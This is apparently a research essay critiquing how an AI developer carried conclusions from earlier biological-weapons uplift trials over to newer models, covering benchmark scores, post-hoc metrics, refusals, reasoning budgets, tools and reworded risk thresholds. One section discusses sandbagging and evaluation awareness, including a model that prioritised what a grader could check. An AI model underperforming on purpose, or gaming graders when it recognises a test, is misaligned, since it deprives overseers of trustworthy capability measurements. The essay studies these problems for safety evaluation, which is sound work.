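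Developers therefore need to replace saturated tests. Epoch AI found that most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk had saturated, with the virology questions as an exception. Anthropic's Mythos Preview assessment omitted the chemical and biological tests that Opus 4.5 had saturated. In its tests of AI research ability, Anthropic stopped reporting tasks with a maximum score and kept open-ended ones, such as speeding up a program, which is scored by how many times faster the program runs. A developer that switches to a new test has to run the reference model on it too, so it needs to keep that model available.

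### The two higher scores

Anthropic concluded that neither of Opus 4.8's two higher scores indicated a material increase in uplift, and it gave a separate reason for each.

In the screening test, the automated grading script credited Opus 4.8 with successful designs for seven of the ten pathogens and Mythos Preview with none. If each pathogen counts as one independent attempt, a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than two of 1,000 comparisons. Anthropic believes the script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview, and says it does not rely on this test for decisions about its thresholds.

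This explanation is plausible, because a year earlier Anthropic had noticed that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 lost marks on criterion 1 for approaching molecular biology techniques differently from older models. But in April 2026 Anthropic reported Mythos Preview's low score simply as weaker performance. It gave the grading explanation in May, when the score had become an obstacle to the comparison.

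If the script is unreliable, so are the results from the same test that support Anthropic's conclusion. Opus 4.8's low score on criterion 1 (0.30 against 0.842) might come from the same kind of error. Dropping the whole test would be consistent, and would leave 14 lower scores, one tie and one higher score. Better still, experts could regrade both models' designs without knowing which model produced them.

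The other exception is in the RNA test, where Opus 4.8 was better at ranking the full set of sequences. Anthropic argues that someone trying to optimise a sequence would make only the most promising candidates, so the ranking at the top matters most. It therefore added a measure that covers only the top 5% of sequences, and on that measure Opus 4.8 did far worse than Mythos Preview. It also added the median design score, because it found the two new measures separate recent models better. Each model had won on one of the two original measures, and Mythos Preview now leads on three of the four.

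The argument about real use is sensible, and Anthropic would have had a strong case if it had chosen the measure before testing Opus 4.8. Because it added the measure in response to the result, readers can't tell whether it would still have done so if the new measure had favoured Opus 4.8. Anthropic might not have needed the argument, because the difference was only 0.018. With eight attempts per model, that difference would be statistically significant only if individual attempts had a standard deviation of about 0.02 or less. Chance could easily explain a gap of that size, but a test with that much noise also could not show that Opus 4.8 was no better.

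A third exception, which gets less attention, is among the nine general life-science results that Anthropic also cites in support of its comparison. Opus 4.8 was behind Mythos Preview on seven of these and tied on one, but it was ahead on a set of hard data-analysis problems that human experts had failed to solve (40.0% solved against 29.6%). Anthropic discloses this result but does not explain why it should be discounted. The nine results exclude a separate test of literature research, in which Opus 4.8 did better on questions about patents (68.8% against 64.3%), but patent searches seem unlikely to matter much here. Solving biological problems that experts could not solve is more relevant to CB-2, which concerns models that can replace scarce experts.

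### How strictly to apply the rule

The objection to Anthropic's reasoning is that equivalence requires the new model not to be better at any relevant skill. A model that is worse at 16 skills and better at two might still give more help, if those two were the ones its users lacked. And if a developer may explain away exceptions after seeing them, it could carry a conclusion forward whatever the scores were.

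A strict rule would often reject models that really are weaker. If Opus 4.8 were truly worse on each of the 18 unsaturated measures by two standard errors of the difference, and the measures were independent, it would still score higher on at least one about a third of the time. If the true gaps were only one standard error, that would happen 96% of the time.

Both points are right, and the solution is to decide how to treat exceptions before there are any. A reasonable rule might have these parts:

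- On the few tests closest to the trial's task, the new model must pass every time. Any failure means that the old conclusion does not carry over.
- On other tests, a higher score leads to a fresh run with new questions or more attempts. If the increase disappears, the developer publishes both results and goes on.
- If the developer suspects a grading error, independent experts regrade both models' answers on the whole test.
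- A measure that the developer invents after seeing the scores can count for the next model, but it cannot clear this one.
- If an increase survives these checks, the developer tests that particular skill with people.

By this standard, Anthropic's overall judgement about Opus 4.8 was probably right, but its comparison did not fully establish it. Opus 4.8 scored clearly lower on the virology questions and in protocol troubleshooting, and lower on all five AAV measures, so it is unlikely to be the more capable model for this purpose. However, the strict condition was not met, and the case for setting the exceptions aside depends on explanations Anthropic gave afterwards. Regrading the screening test and repeating the RNA test would have taken far less work than a new trial.

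### Small increases over several models

Tolerated increases add up if the reference model changes at each step, so a margin of 0.02 allows a total rise of 0.10 after five steps. A developer that only checks for statistically significant increases could allow a much larger rise. On a test of 322 questions, it could accept an observed rise of about 0.06 at every step, or more than 0.3 after five.

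Small gains between successive models may have added up on an automated test of creative biology. Anthropic reported scores of 0.41 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.45 for Opus 4, with an error of ±0.08 for Opus 4, and took their similarity as weak evidence against a large increase in capability. It also warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold. Opus 4.5 later scored 0.524 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.603. No step was larger than 0.08, but if the test stayed the same, the total rise from Sonnet 3.7 was 0.19.

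Anthropic avoided such a chain for Opus 4.8 by comparing it with Mythos Preview, which people had used in a trial, rather than with its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.7. A developer that keeps the same reference model but changes the questions, tools or grading should rerun that model rather than reuse its old scores.

### What outsiders need to see

*STREAM (ChemBio)* contains 28 criteria for reporting automated evaluations, and several of them are essential for checking a bridging argument. A developer should report how many questions each test had, the exact model version it tested, which safeguards were active and how it elicited the model's best performance. It should also report the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty and whether it set its thresholds before or after testing, and explain what evidence would have changed its conclusion. The standard requires all of this in one document,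 so that readers don't have to piece it together from earlier reports.

Developers have often left these details out. Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the 2025 reports from OpenAI on o3, Anthropic on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind on Gemini 2.5 Pro. None fully described how the developer elicited the model's performance, and none stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusion. The Gemini report gave confidence intervals for the virology questions but no human baseline, while the other two gave the baseline but no intervals.

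In its report on Opus 4.8, Anthropic did better on some points. It gave the number of attempts and the computing budget for the RNA and AAV tests, plotted individual runs, and disclosed its two exceptions. But the score table has no error bars or question counts, and Anthropic did not say which scores would have led it to run a new trial. Readers have to find the number of virology questions elsewhere and guess at the rest.

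A bridging argument also needs figures that a report on a single model does not. Miller recommends publishing the difference between each pair of models, its standard error and the correlation between their results. If the developer also published the margin for each test and the date it set that margin, an outsider could repeat the whole comparison. The developer can publish all of these figures without revealing anything about how to make a weapon.

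Some details, such as the test questions, are too sensitive to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* allows the developer to show these to an independent body, which then confirms publicly that it has seen them. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic for disclosing no outside assessment of that model's chemical and biological risks. An assessor with both models' answers to every question could calculate the paired differences, regrade disputed tests and check whether the developer had added any measures after seeing the results.

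## Checking for changes in elicitation, tools and reasoning

A new model can give people more help than the old trial suggests, even if it passes a careful comparison of scores. Its scores may be too low because the tests failed to bring out what it can do. Or the scores may be accurate, but people use the model with better tools, more computing time or more experience than the trial's participants had. A developer has to check for each problem separately, because better testing corrects low scores but doesn't account for a search tool added a month after release.

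Tests that understate a model's capabilities are dangerous mainly when that model is the new one. It may then seem to score no higher than the reference model (premise 2) when it is actually stronger, and the developer releases a model that should have had a trial. Understating the reference model makes the new one look stronger by comparison, so at worst the developer runs an unnecessary trial.

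### Refusals

In April 2026 SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against other leading models, with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off for the new model. The later version refused almost no questions on the question-and-answer tests. Among the comparison models, GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions on a test about dangerous human pathogens, and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of that test and over half of a molecular biology test.

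SecureBio corrected for this by scoring each model only on the questions it answered, and it marked on its charts any model that refused more than a quarter of a test. The correction can change which model scores higher. On a test of very rare expert knowledge, GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions and scored 57.2% on the rest, while GPT-5.5 refused 4.9% and scored 53.2%. If refusals count as wrong answers, GPT-5.4 drops to about 48% and GPT-5.5 to no less than 51%.

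Neither method is right in general. Leaving refusals out assumes the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. Those are probably the ones closest to weapons work, which matter most here. For Opus 4 on the pathogen test, the corrected score covers fewer than one question in ten, so the score it would get if it answered every question could be almost anything.

A developer can at least calculate the range. If a model refuses a share f of the questions and answers a share a of the others correctly, its score on the whole test without refusals would lie between

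(1 − f)a and (1 − f)a + f.

A cautious comparison uses the top of the range for the new model and the bottom for the reference model. With a refusal rate of 35%, the range is 35 points wide, so hardly any new model would pass. The practical solution is to test a helpful-only version.

Anthropic did this for some of its tests of Claude Opus 4.8. It found that the standard model's refusals lowered its scores on some of the tests for known weapons (CB-1), so it ran those on a helpful-only version. It ran the AAV prediction test on the standard model, which generally did not refuse that task. The CB-1 comparison with Mythos Preview was therefore probably fairer than the system card's general description of the testing suggests.

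Refusals are also not always easy to define. In one of SecureBio's agentic tests, on screening DNA orders, GPT-5.5 fully or partly refused 23% of the attempts but usually still submitted a partly correct answer. In another, a protein-design project with nine tasks, it stated a refusal in every run of the planning task, then often produced a plan that met many of the criteria. SecureBio reported scores with and without refused attempts, and found that too few unrefused attempts remained in the protein-design test to conclude much. Excluding every attempt that contains a refusal discards evidence of what the model can do, so graders should also score whatever the model produced after refusing.

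### Weak prompts, small budgets and broken tools

The EU Code of Practice requires developers to minimise under-elicitation, or testing that fails to bring out a model's full ability. Their elicitation methods must also match what a likely misuser could do. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had reported about elicitation for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. For its chemical and biological tests, Anthropic reported using extended reasoning, tools, helpful-only versions of the model, repeated attempts and prompts revised after studying the model's failures. OpenAI reported using custom training and prompting "where relevant", but did not specify in its system card which tests used them. The institute found no mention of such methods from five of the eight companies.

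Prompts can also favour one of the two models. If a developer spent months refining its prompts for the reference model and then reuses them unchanged, the new model may do worse only because it needs different instructions. The developer should spend about as much effort on prompts for the new model as it did on those for the reference model.

Giving both models the same computing budget does not guarantee a fair comparison either. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine, cybersecurity and general expert knowledge, and allowed each model far more tokens than such tests usually do. As the token budget grew on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the two oldest of six models stopped improving early, while the newer ones generally kept improving.

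Two models could therefore tie on a short test and score very differently on a long one. Suppose that both score 0.40 with a budget of 100,000 tokens, but that with five million the reference model scores 0.45 and the new one 0.55. A developer that ran only the short test would wrongly conclude that the models are equally capable, even though it tested both under the same conditions. This could easily happen with a small, cheap new model that has less knowledge than the reference model but gains more from long reasoning.

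The bias can also go the other way. McFadyen and colleagues found that older models gained more from splitting a fixed budget into several independent attempts. A test may therefore favor the older model if it uses many short attempts, and the newer one if it uses a single long attempt. They recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range, especially for safety decisions.

Broken or awkward tools lower scores. SecureBio's reviewers noticed that GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology in the agentic tests but sometimes made simple errors, such as wrong indentation in a script it submitted. A person working with the model could often fix such an error in seconds, or paste the error message back and ask for a correction. Limits on how often a model can call a tool, as in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 5, can also lower its score.

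Human trials have the same kind of problem. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI scored 0.534 on one long virology task and novices without it scored 0.582. The researchers had accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions and had given everyone the scientific paper that described the method. They think giving out the paper probably explains the lack of uplift, since finding it would have been much of the work. If a developer applied this null result to a newer model, its conclusion would mostly reflect how the task was designed.

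Most of these faults take little work to find. The developer can rerun the reference model with the current software to check that it gets its old score, and submit a known correct answer to check that the grader gives full marks. Researchers can then read a sample of the new model's failures and separate those caused by a lack of knowledge from those caused by a token limit, a lost connection or misread instructions.

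### Awareness of being tested

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. In its system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic cites a measurement by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The model could tell real records of use from synthetic reproductions of the same tasks with 79% accuracy, whereas guessing would be right half the time if the two kinds were equally common. When Anthropic asked the model to rate how likely various transcripts were to be evaluations, it easily picked out fully simulated sessions but had more trouble with sessions that Anthropic had built from real ones in a working coding environment.

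These results show that the model can distinguish evaluation from deployment when it has to, but not how often it considers the question unprompted or whether it acts on the answer. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines models' propensity to make this distinction as well as their ability to do so.

A model's ability to recognize a test hardly matters for most biology tests, because a multiple-choice question about virology looks like an exam question and any capable model can probably tell. A bridging argument depends on whether recognizing the test lowers the score, but it could just as well raise it. In one attempt at the DNA screening test, the helpful-only version of Opus 4.8 reasoned about which part of its answer a grader could check, and prioritized that part. If a model tries hard to satisfy the grader, its score may overstate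 how much it would help an ordinary user.

### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, for instance to avoid the restrictions a high score would bring. Anthropic found no clear sandbagging in 780 transcripts of Opus 4.8's dangerous-capability tests. Of these, 500 came from the CB-1 tests, 240 from tests of AI research ability and 40 from the AAV test. Mythos Preview graded each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort, and a researcher read the five it flagged. In four, Opus 4.8 was weighing trade-offs in a difficult task, and in the fifth it briefly produced gibberish and then corrected itself.

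If the grader would have caught every case, zero in 780 puts the true rate in transcripts like these below about 0.4%. However, a transcript contains only the reasoning that the model writes down. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, makes this point and argues that Anthropic underestimated evaluation awareness. It also points out that the evaluators are largely from the same model family, so they may share assumptions with the model they grade.

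The sample also left out the RNA test, although it was one of only two tests for the higher threshold, CB-2. Anthropic had relied on Opus 4.8's poor predictions for the top sequences in that test to argue that the model was no more dangerous than Mythos Preview. There is no sign that Opus 4.8 held back on the RNA test, but a check for sandbagging should start with the low scores that the argument depends on most.

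Anthropic also suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, a method that does not depend on what the model writes, and saw only modest changes in behaviour. That experiment concerned how the model behaves, so repeating it on the biology questions would be more relevant to a bridging argument. Another option is to train a copy of the model briefly on correct answers to similar questions. If a handful of examples raises its score a lot, the model probably had the knowledge already.

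The evidence so far gives little reason to think that sandbagging explains recent models' scores. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 had also found no instances of it. Refusals and small budgets are better documented and easier to fix, so most developers should probably deal with them first.

### Longer reasoning after release

Even if the developer has fixed all of this and the new model really does score no higher than the reference model, people may still get more help than the trial showed because they use the model in better conditions. Premise 5 therefore requires that conditions have not become more favourable. It is false if, for example, a company lets users run the model for longer on each question.

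The effect of longer reasoning can be large. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much the same models gained when they raised the budget from a typical level to a much higher one:

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

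A 12-point gain is six times the 2-point (0.02) margin used as an example in the comparison of scores. If reasoning time affected scores on a biology test as it does on Humanity's Last Exam, changing it could outweigh any difference between two similar models.

However, none of the seven benchmarks tests biological weapons skills, and the gains differed a lot between models. The researchers also gave credit if any of a model's answers was correct, so a user who cannot recognise the correct one would gain less. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the model got feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it did not. Someone in a laboratory gets this kind of feedback when an experiment fails, though it is slow, expensive and often hard to interpret.

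Anthropic's RNA test gives some evidence from biology. In an additional version of the test, each model could read eight earlier attempts by Mythos Preview and had twice the tokens and 24 hours of tool use instead of two. Both Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did better in this version. The earlier attempts may account for much of the improvement, so the result does not isolate the effect of extra time.

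The developer can check for this by measuring performance on the most relevant tests at several budgets, up to the largest that a well-funded user could buy. This doesn't require a separate run for each budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, uses finished runs to work out which would have succeeded under a lower limit. More spending improved results on one of its two security benchmarks but not reliably on the other, so applying a general correction to every test would be a mistake. If the new model's score is still rising at the largest budget, the developer has measured only a lower bound. It could then cap reasoning time in the released product at the level it tested.

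### Web search, biological software and agents

New tools also make conditions more favourable, but they help some models more than others. In the AAV test, access to a protein language model (a model trained on protein sequences) raised Opus 4.8's score from 0.798 to 0.831, but Mythos Preview's only from 0.837 to 0.844. This cut Mythos Preview's lead by two-thirds, from 0.039 to 0.013.

With only eight attempts per model, part of this could be chance. But good software plausibly helps a weaker model more, because it supplies knowledge that the stronger model already has. If so, two models' scores without tools don't reliably predict how they compare with tools. This undermines premise 3, that uplift depends only on the scores.

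Web search is harder to measure because it can make a model look more able than it is. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers an early product that searched the web and wrote long reports. OpenAI tested it with and without browsing, and warned that a browsing model might find a test's answers online. In a bridging argument, this error is dangerous if it inflates the reference model's score, because a later model tested on unpublished questions would then look weaker by comparison than it really is. Both models should have the same search tools, and the questions should never have appeared online.

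Agents that carry out steps themselves are a bigger change, since the trial may have tested whether people could do those steps by hand. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes a benchmark in which agents with software tools design pieces of DNA and write code for a laboratory robot. On all three of the benchmark's tasks, every model scored higher than the median score of a group of PhD biologists. The models did better on the tasks with well-documented methods than on the one that needed more creativity.

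SecureBio also tried the robot task in a real laboratory in June 2025. A human assistant gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high the kit's instructions and photographs of the equipment, and passed error messages back to it. The model wrote the robot's program, and the DNA assembly worked in all three runs.

Three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and the experiment needed a robot and someone to set it up. SecureBio does not think its results show that AI has definitively made bioweapons easier to develop. But most participants in the 2025 laboratory trial failed at DNA assembly, among other tasks. A null result from people working by hand is weak evidence about a product that can operate the equipment for them. A developer planning to release one should run the trial's task with the agent and equipment included, even if the model has not changed.

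### Images and voice

In the robot experiment, SecureBio chose o4-mini-high partly because it was unusually good with images. Text-only tests would not have revealed that strength. If a new model handles images better than the reference model and the tests include no images, premise 3 fails because the scores leave out an ability that affects how much the model helps people. If the developer adds image or voice features after release, premise 5 fails because conditions have changed.

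Little public evidence exists on the size of the effect. Many participants in the 2025 laboratory trial never uploaded an image, so it may show little about the effect of routinely sending photographs of one's work. Voice could also matter, because someone wearing gloves can talk to a model more easily than type, but no public uplift trial appears to have measured the effect of voice.

Some checks are still easy. SecureBio reports virology results for the full test, which includes images, and for the text-only questions, so a developer can compare the old and new models on each part. Equal totals may hide a better score on images. The developer can also show both models any photographs that participants took in the old trial and ask experts to grade the advice. A small pilot with harmless laboratory tasks would show whether people ask for help more often when they can speak to the model.

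### Fine-tuning after release

Once somebody fine-tunes a model, the developer's scores no longer describe the model in use. Premise 2, that the new model scores no higher than the reference, may then hold for the released version but fail for the modified one. The risk is greatest when anyone can download the weights, since a company that hosts its own model can screen fine-tuning data or decline to offer fine-tuning.

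OpenAI warned in 2025 that fine-tuning could bring out abilities its tests had missed, but did not report a measured effect. Deep Research is an example of what extra training can do. OpenAI made it by further training an early version of o3 on browsing tasks, which taught the model to search, read files and combine information from many websites into a report.

The most direct check is for the developer to fine-tune a copy of the new model on relevant but harmless biology and repeat the tests before release. It should compare the results with those of a reference model given similar training. If the developer plans to release the weights, it should also assume that somebody will train the refusals away, so any conclusion that depended on them would no longer apply.

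### Users who have grown more skilled

Premise 5 also fails if people get better at using the same model. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, and this effect came up repeatedly. One interviewee expected a complete novice to show little uplift at first, but thought the same person might succeed at the same task after six months of practice. Another said that repeating a study after six months would give different results because people would be more familiar with the tools.

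How much practice helps is uncertain because nobody seems to have tested the same people before and after months of it. But the novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* scored only about half as well as the models alone on the molecular biology test, so learning to use all of the models' ability would nearly double their scores. On most of the tests, the AI group's scores also rose as participants kept working while the control group's hardly changed, so a trial that stops early may understate uplift.

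Hong and colleagues gave their participants only a short introduction to AI models, and many people now have far more practice than that. A developer can check whether the extra practice matters by giving a few experienced AI users the trial's original task with the *original* model. If they do much better than the first participants, the old result is out of date even for that model and cannot support a conclusion about a new one. The interviewed practitioners also suggested measuring each participant's skill and balancing it across the groups.

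### Models and comparison groups that change

The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and covered 16 studies, six of them mainly about biology. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people, of whom 16 took part, and only one of those 16 worked at an AI company. The interviews are good evidence of the problems researchers run into, but not of how common or large those problems are.

A model can change during a study while keeping the same name. A researcher planning a cybersecurity trial noticed that a public model had started to refuse more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If participants get different versions at the same time, the comparison between groups can become invalid. If everyone gets the update together, the trial measures the effect of a changing system rather than of one model. A later developer then can't say exactly which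 model the conclusion covers. The practitioners wanted companies to guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study. A company that plans to reuse its own trial should also keep the exact version that participants used.

Uplift is measured against a comparison group, and that group changes too, because ordinary web search now includes AI-written answers. The control group in the novice study was told to use a plain list of web results to avoid these answers. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the control group's devices and on the laboratory's network.

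Better free resources can make uplift appear to fall while the danger stays the same. In the novice study, people with AI scored 0.277 on the virology test and people without it scored 0.051, a ratio of 5.4. If the control group could reach 0.20 with free tools a few years later, and people with AI still scored 0.277, the ratio would fall to 1.4. A developer might conclude that its latest model is safer, when only the control group's score has changed. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem, a term Anthropic also used to describe small gains between models.

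Using today's free resources as the baseline can be defended on the same grounds as the EU's rule for older models, that people can already get the help elsewhere. But over a series of releases, this baseline hides the total increase in what people can do. If each of five models lets people do 1.2 times as well as the free tools of its day, and each then becomes a free tool itself, people end up doing about 2.5 times as well as at the start, even though each trial would show only a modest effect.

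A fixed baseline avoids this. Anthropic assesses uplift against what a well-resourced team could do without frontier models, and gives the best models available in 2023 as an example of what such a team might have. A trial whose control group uses the free AI tools of 2026 would understate uplift by that standard. The opposite mismatch is safer, because an old trial whose control group had no AI probably overstates what the model adds if the level of concern assumes people have free AI tools.

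One of the practitioners also pointed out that a trial shows how well people use an AI model now, while a safety decision is often about how well they will use it over the next few years. This difference is easily overlooked in a bridging argument.

### A checklist of trial and release conditions

A developer should list the conditions of an old trial alongside those of the planned release before relying on the trial. It can ignore differences that make the model harder to use. For each difference that makes the model easier to use, it should run a check like those above and compare the gain with the margin the trial left. If it can't measure the gain, it should either restrict the release to match the trial, for example by leaving out a tool, or not carry the conclusion forward. It needs to repeat the comparison if it adds a feature later.

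The middle column below uses the 2025 laboratory trial as an example.

| Condition | In the trial | Release conditions that would give more help |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | No safety classifiers | A model that refuses less than the trial's models did |
| Reasoning | What the models of mid-2025 offered | Longer reasoning or more attempts |
| Tools | Language models and ordinary web resources | Agents that run biological software or laboratory equipment |
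| Images and voice | Image uploads, which 40% of the AI group never used | Live video, voice, or users who routinely send photographs |
| Fine-tuning | Models supplied by three companies | Downloadable weights or a fine-tuning service |
| Skill with AI | Four hours of training | Users with months or years of practice |
| Time | Up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Projects that can continue for longer |
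| Help from people | No human guidance and no posting on forums | Teams, or users who can ask an expert |
| Comparison group | Internet access with language models blocked | None, but the level of concern must use the same baseline |

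## How earlier trials have been used in release decisions

Between April and September 2026, Anthropic released several closely matched models but ran new human studies for only some of them. For the others, it relied to varying degrees on the results of human studies of an earlier model. The table covers six of these releases. It concerns CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, because Anthropic already treated its recent models as past CB-1 and so had no reassuring CB-1 conclusion to reuse.

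| Release | New human evidence on chemical and biological risk | Source of the CB-2 conclusion | Age of the human evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | Uplift trials and expert red-teaming | Direct assessment | New |
| Opus 4.8, 28 May | None | Repeated from Mythos Preview | At least 7 weeks |
| Mythos 5, 9 June | Uplift trials, expert red-teaming and a planning exercise | Direct assessment | New |
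| Sonnet 5, 30 June | None | Repeated from Opus 4.8 | At least 12 weeks |
| Opus 5, 24 July | None | Comparison with Mythos 5 | At least 6 weeks |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Red-teaming and a planning exercise | Direct assessment | New |

Ages are measured from the system card that reported the human evidence, so the studies themselves are older. Opus 4.7, released in April, is not in the table. Anthropic later cited an inherited bound for that model, but the bound concerns research automation and doesn't show how the company reached its biological conclusion.

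### Opus 4.8 and the Mythos Preview trials

Seven weeks after publishing the Mythos Preview trials, Anthropic released Opus 4.8 without a new trial, expert red-teaming or any other study involving human participants. The company ran only automated tests, judged Opus 4.8 no stronger than Mythos Preview overall, and repeated the earlier CB-2 conclusion.

In that conclusion, Anthropic judged that the model gave limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but it was uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already had the expertise. Only the first judgment is a rule-out. Both carried over to Opus 4.8, and comparing scores could not resolve the uncertainty left by the original trials.

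Anthropic also wrote that preliminary results from new CB-2 tests, still in development, made it somewhat more confident that its existing models fell short of the threshold. It had not published those results, so outsiders could not tell how much they strengthened the evidence.

The argument about chemical weapons was weaker. Red-teamers had found that Mythos Preview was good at drawing together the chemical literature, which would save an attacker time, but that its reasoning was sometimes sloppy enough to make an attempt fail. Anthropic did no chemical red-teaming of Opus 4.8. It described the model's chemical risk as "bounded by these prior findings" because the model was no more capable overall than Mythos Preview on the *biological* tests or on one test of organic chemistry.

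A single chemistry test is weak support for that claim. The earlier findings also came from red-teaming, which doesn't measure the difference between how people perform with and without the model. And a new model could become less sloppy without knowing any more chemistry. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 was much better than earlier models at pointing out flaws in code. If that carefulness extended to chemistry, which nobody tested, users might catch more of the errors that had limited Mythos Preview.

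Opus 4.8 also reached far more people than Mythos Preview because it went on general release. Wider access lets more people ask for help, though it doesn't change how much help the model gives each of them. When Anthropic assessed the risk that Opus 4.8 would itself act against human wishes, it added two ways general access could lead to harm, but it made no similar adjustment to the CB-2 conclusion.

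Anthropic also carried over its conclusion on research automation, without repeating the staff survey it had run for Mythos Preview. But it looked for new examples of Opus 4.8 falling short of Anthropic's researchers, in a sample of about 5,600 work sessions. It found the model inventing details, ignoring corrections and stating guesses as fact when they could easily have been checked. This gave Anthropic some direct evidence that the weaknesses behind the earlier conclusion remained. A few sessions with biologists could have provided the same check for CB-2, and would have cost far less than a trial.

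The scores behind the comparison contained errors. Twelve days after releasing Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported that faulty tool calls had affected some of the model's biology tests without the company noticing. The revised scores differed very little and changed none of Anthropic's assessments, but a larger error would also have been found only after the release.

### The reworded CB-2 threshold

Anthropic also changed the definition of CB-2 in several ways between the two releases. It assessed Mythos Preview under version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and Opus 4.8 under version 3.3, and it printed the two wordings side by side.

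| | Version 3.1 | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Significantly help people make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Substitute for scarce experts, so that a team could complete the whole process without recruiting one |
| Who uses it | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
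| Possible damage | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Point of comparison | None given | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |

Version 3.3 defines the scarce experts as world-leading specialists, of whom there might be a few hundred. Anthropic regards the new wording as a clarification of what it had always meant, and believes its earlier arguments that a model fell short of CB-2 would work equally well under it.

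The obvious objection is that the change made the threshold harder to meet, since a model can significantly help a team without replacing its best specialist. Mythos 5, which Anthropic assessed less than two weeks later, seems to be such a model. Anthropic concluded that it could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success, which is significant help in the ordinary sense. Mythos 5 still fell short of CB-2 because it could not replace most forms of world-class expertise.

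Mythos 5 might not have crossed the old threshold, which required damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Version 3.3 is stricter for developers here, since a model can now reach CB-2 by enabling a less destructive weapon. The example team also has more money and better scientists now, so it needs less from the model, and a weaker one might be enough to reach CB-2. But the largest change seems to be the move from helping experts to replacing them, which makes CB-2 harder to reach.

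An old rule-out is easier to carry forward when the threshold requires a model to give more help. If Mythos Preview could not significantly help a team, it could not replace that team's leading expert either. The lower damage level is harder to deal with, because a finding that a model gives little help with weapons far worse than COVID-19 does not establish that it gives little help with weapons about as bad as COVID-19.

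To cover that gap, Anthropic has to rely on both its verdict on Mythos Preview and the evidence behind it. That evidence seems general enough, because Mythos Preview's weaknesses in scientific reasoning and judgement would hinder either kind of project. Anthropic is therefore probably right that its arguments about Mythos Preview still hold after the rewording.

The objection is stronger for Mythos 5 and for the models that Anthropic later compared with it. Mythos 5 was so close to the threshold that the wording of the definition may have decided the result. Anthropic reported a verdict only under the new definition. Reporting one under the old definition as well would have let readers separate a change in the model from a change in the definition.

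Anthropic also later changed its definition of high concern on an automated test, the DNA-order screening test. In July, a model still reached high concern if it evaded every screening method for at least one pathogen. By September, it had to meet all the criteria for all ten pathogens on every method. The change matters little because Anthropic has lost confidence in the test and plans to retire it, but anyone comparing verdicts from different system cards has to check that the definitions match.

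### What new human studies found for Mythos 5

For Mythos 5, its new frontier model, Anthropic again ran studies with human participants. The results help check the bridging argument because they show what Anthropic would have missed by looking only at some of its automated tests. The table gives scores from the tests Anthropic uses for CB-1, which cover known weapons.

| Model | Long virology task 1 | Long virology task 2 | Virology questions |
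|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.79 | Above 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Opus 5 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.58, on an updated version |

Mythos 5 scored slightly lower than Mythos Preview on all three. Anthropic attributed the lower scores on the long tasks to style rather than reduced capability. Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and often left out small steps that the scoring rubric rewards. A developer that trusted these scores would have concluded that Mythos 5 gave no more help than Mythos Preview and needed no new trial.

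People who used the model came to a different view. An outside panel from the consultancy Deloitte found it more capable overall than Mythos Preview, and expert red-teamers described it as the strongest model they had evaluated. In one uplift trial, five teams, each made up of a biologist with a PhD, an operational expert and an experienced AI user, tried to construct a catastrophic biological scenario. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. In a chemical trial, seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three who had only the internet.

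The strongest evidence for CB-2 capabilities came from a planning exercise with a beneficial goal, protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Six biologists, three of them plant disease specialists and three generalists, each worked with an AI expert for 16 hours. Two of the generalist teams produced better plans than any of the specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

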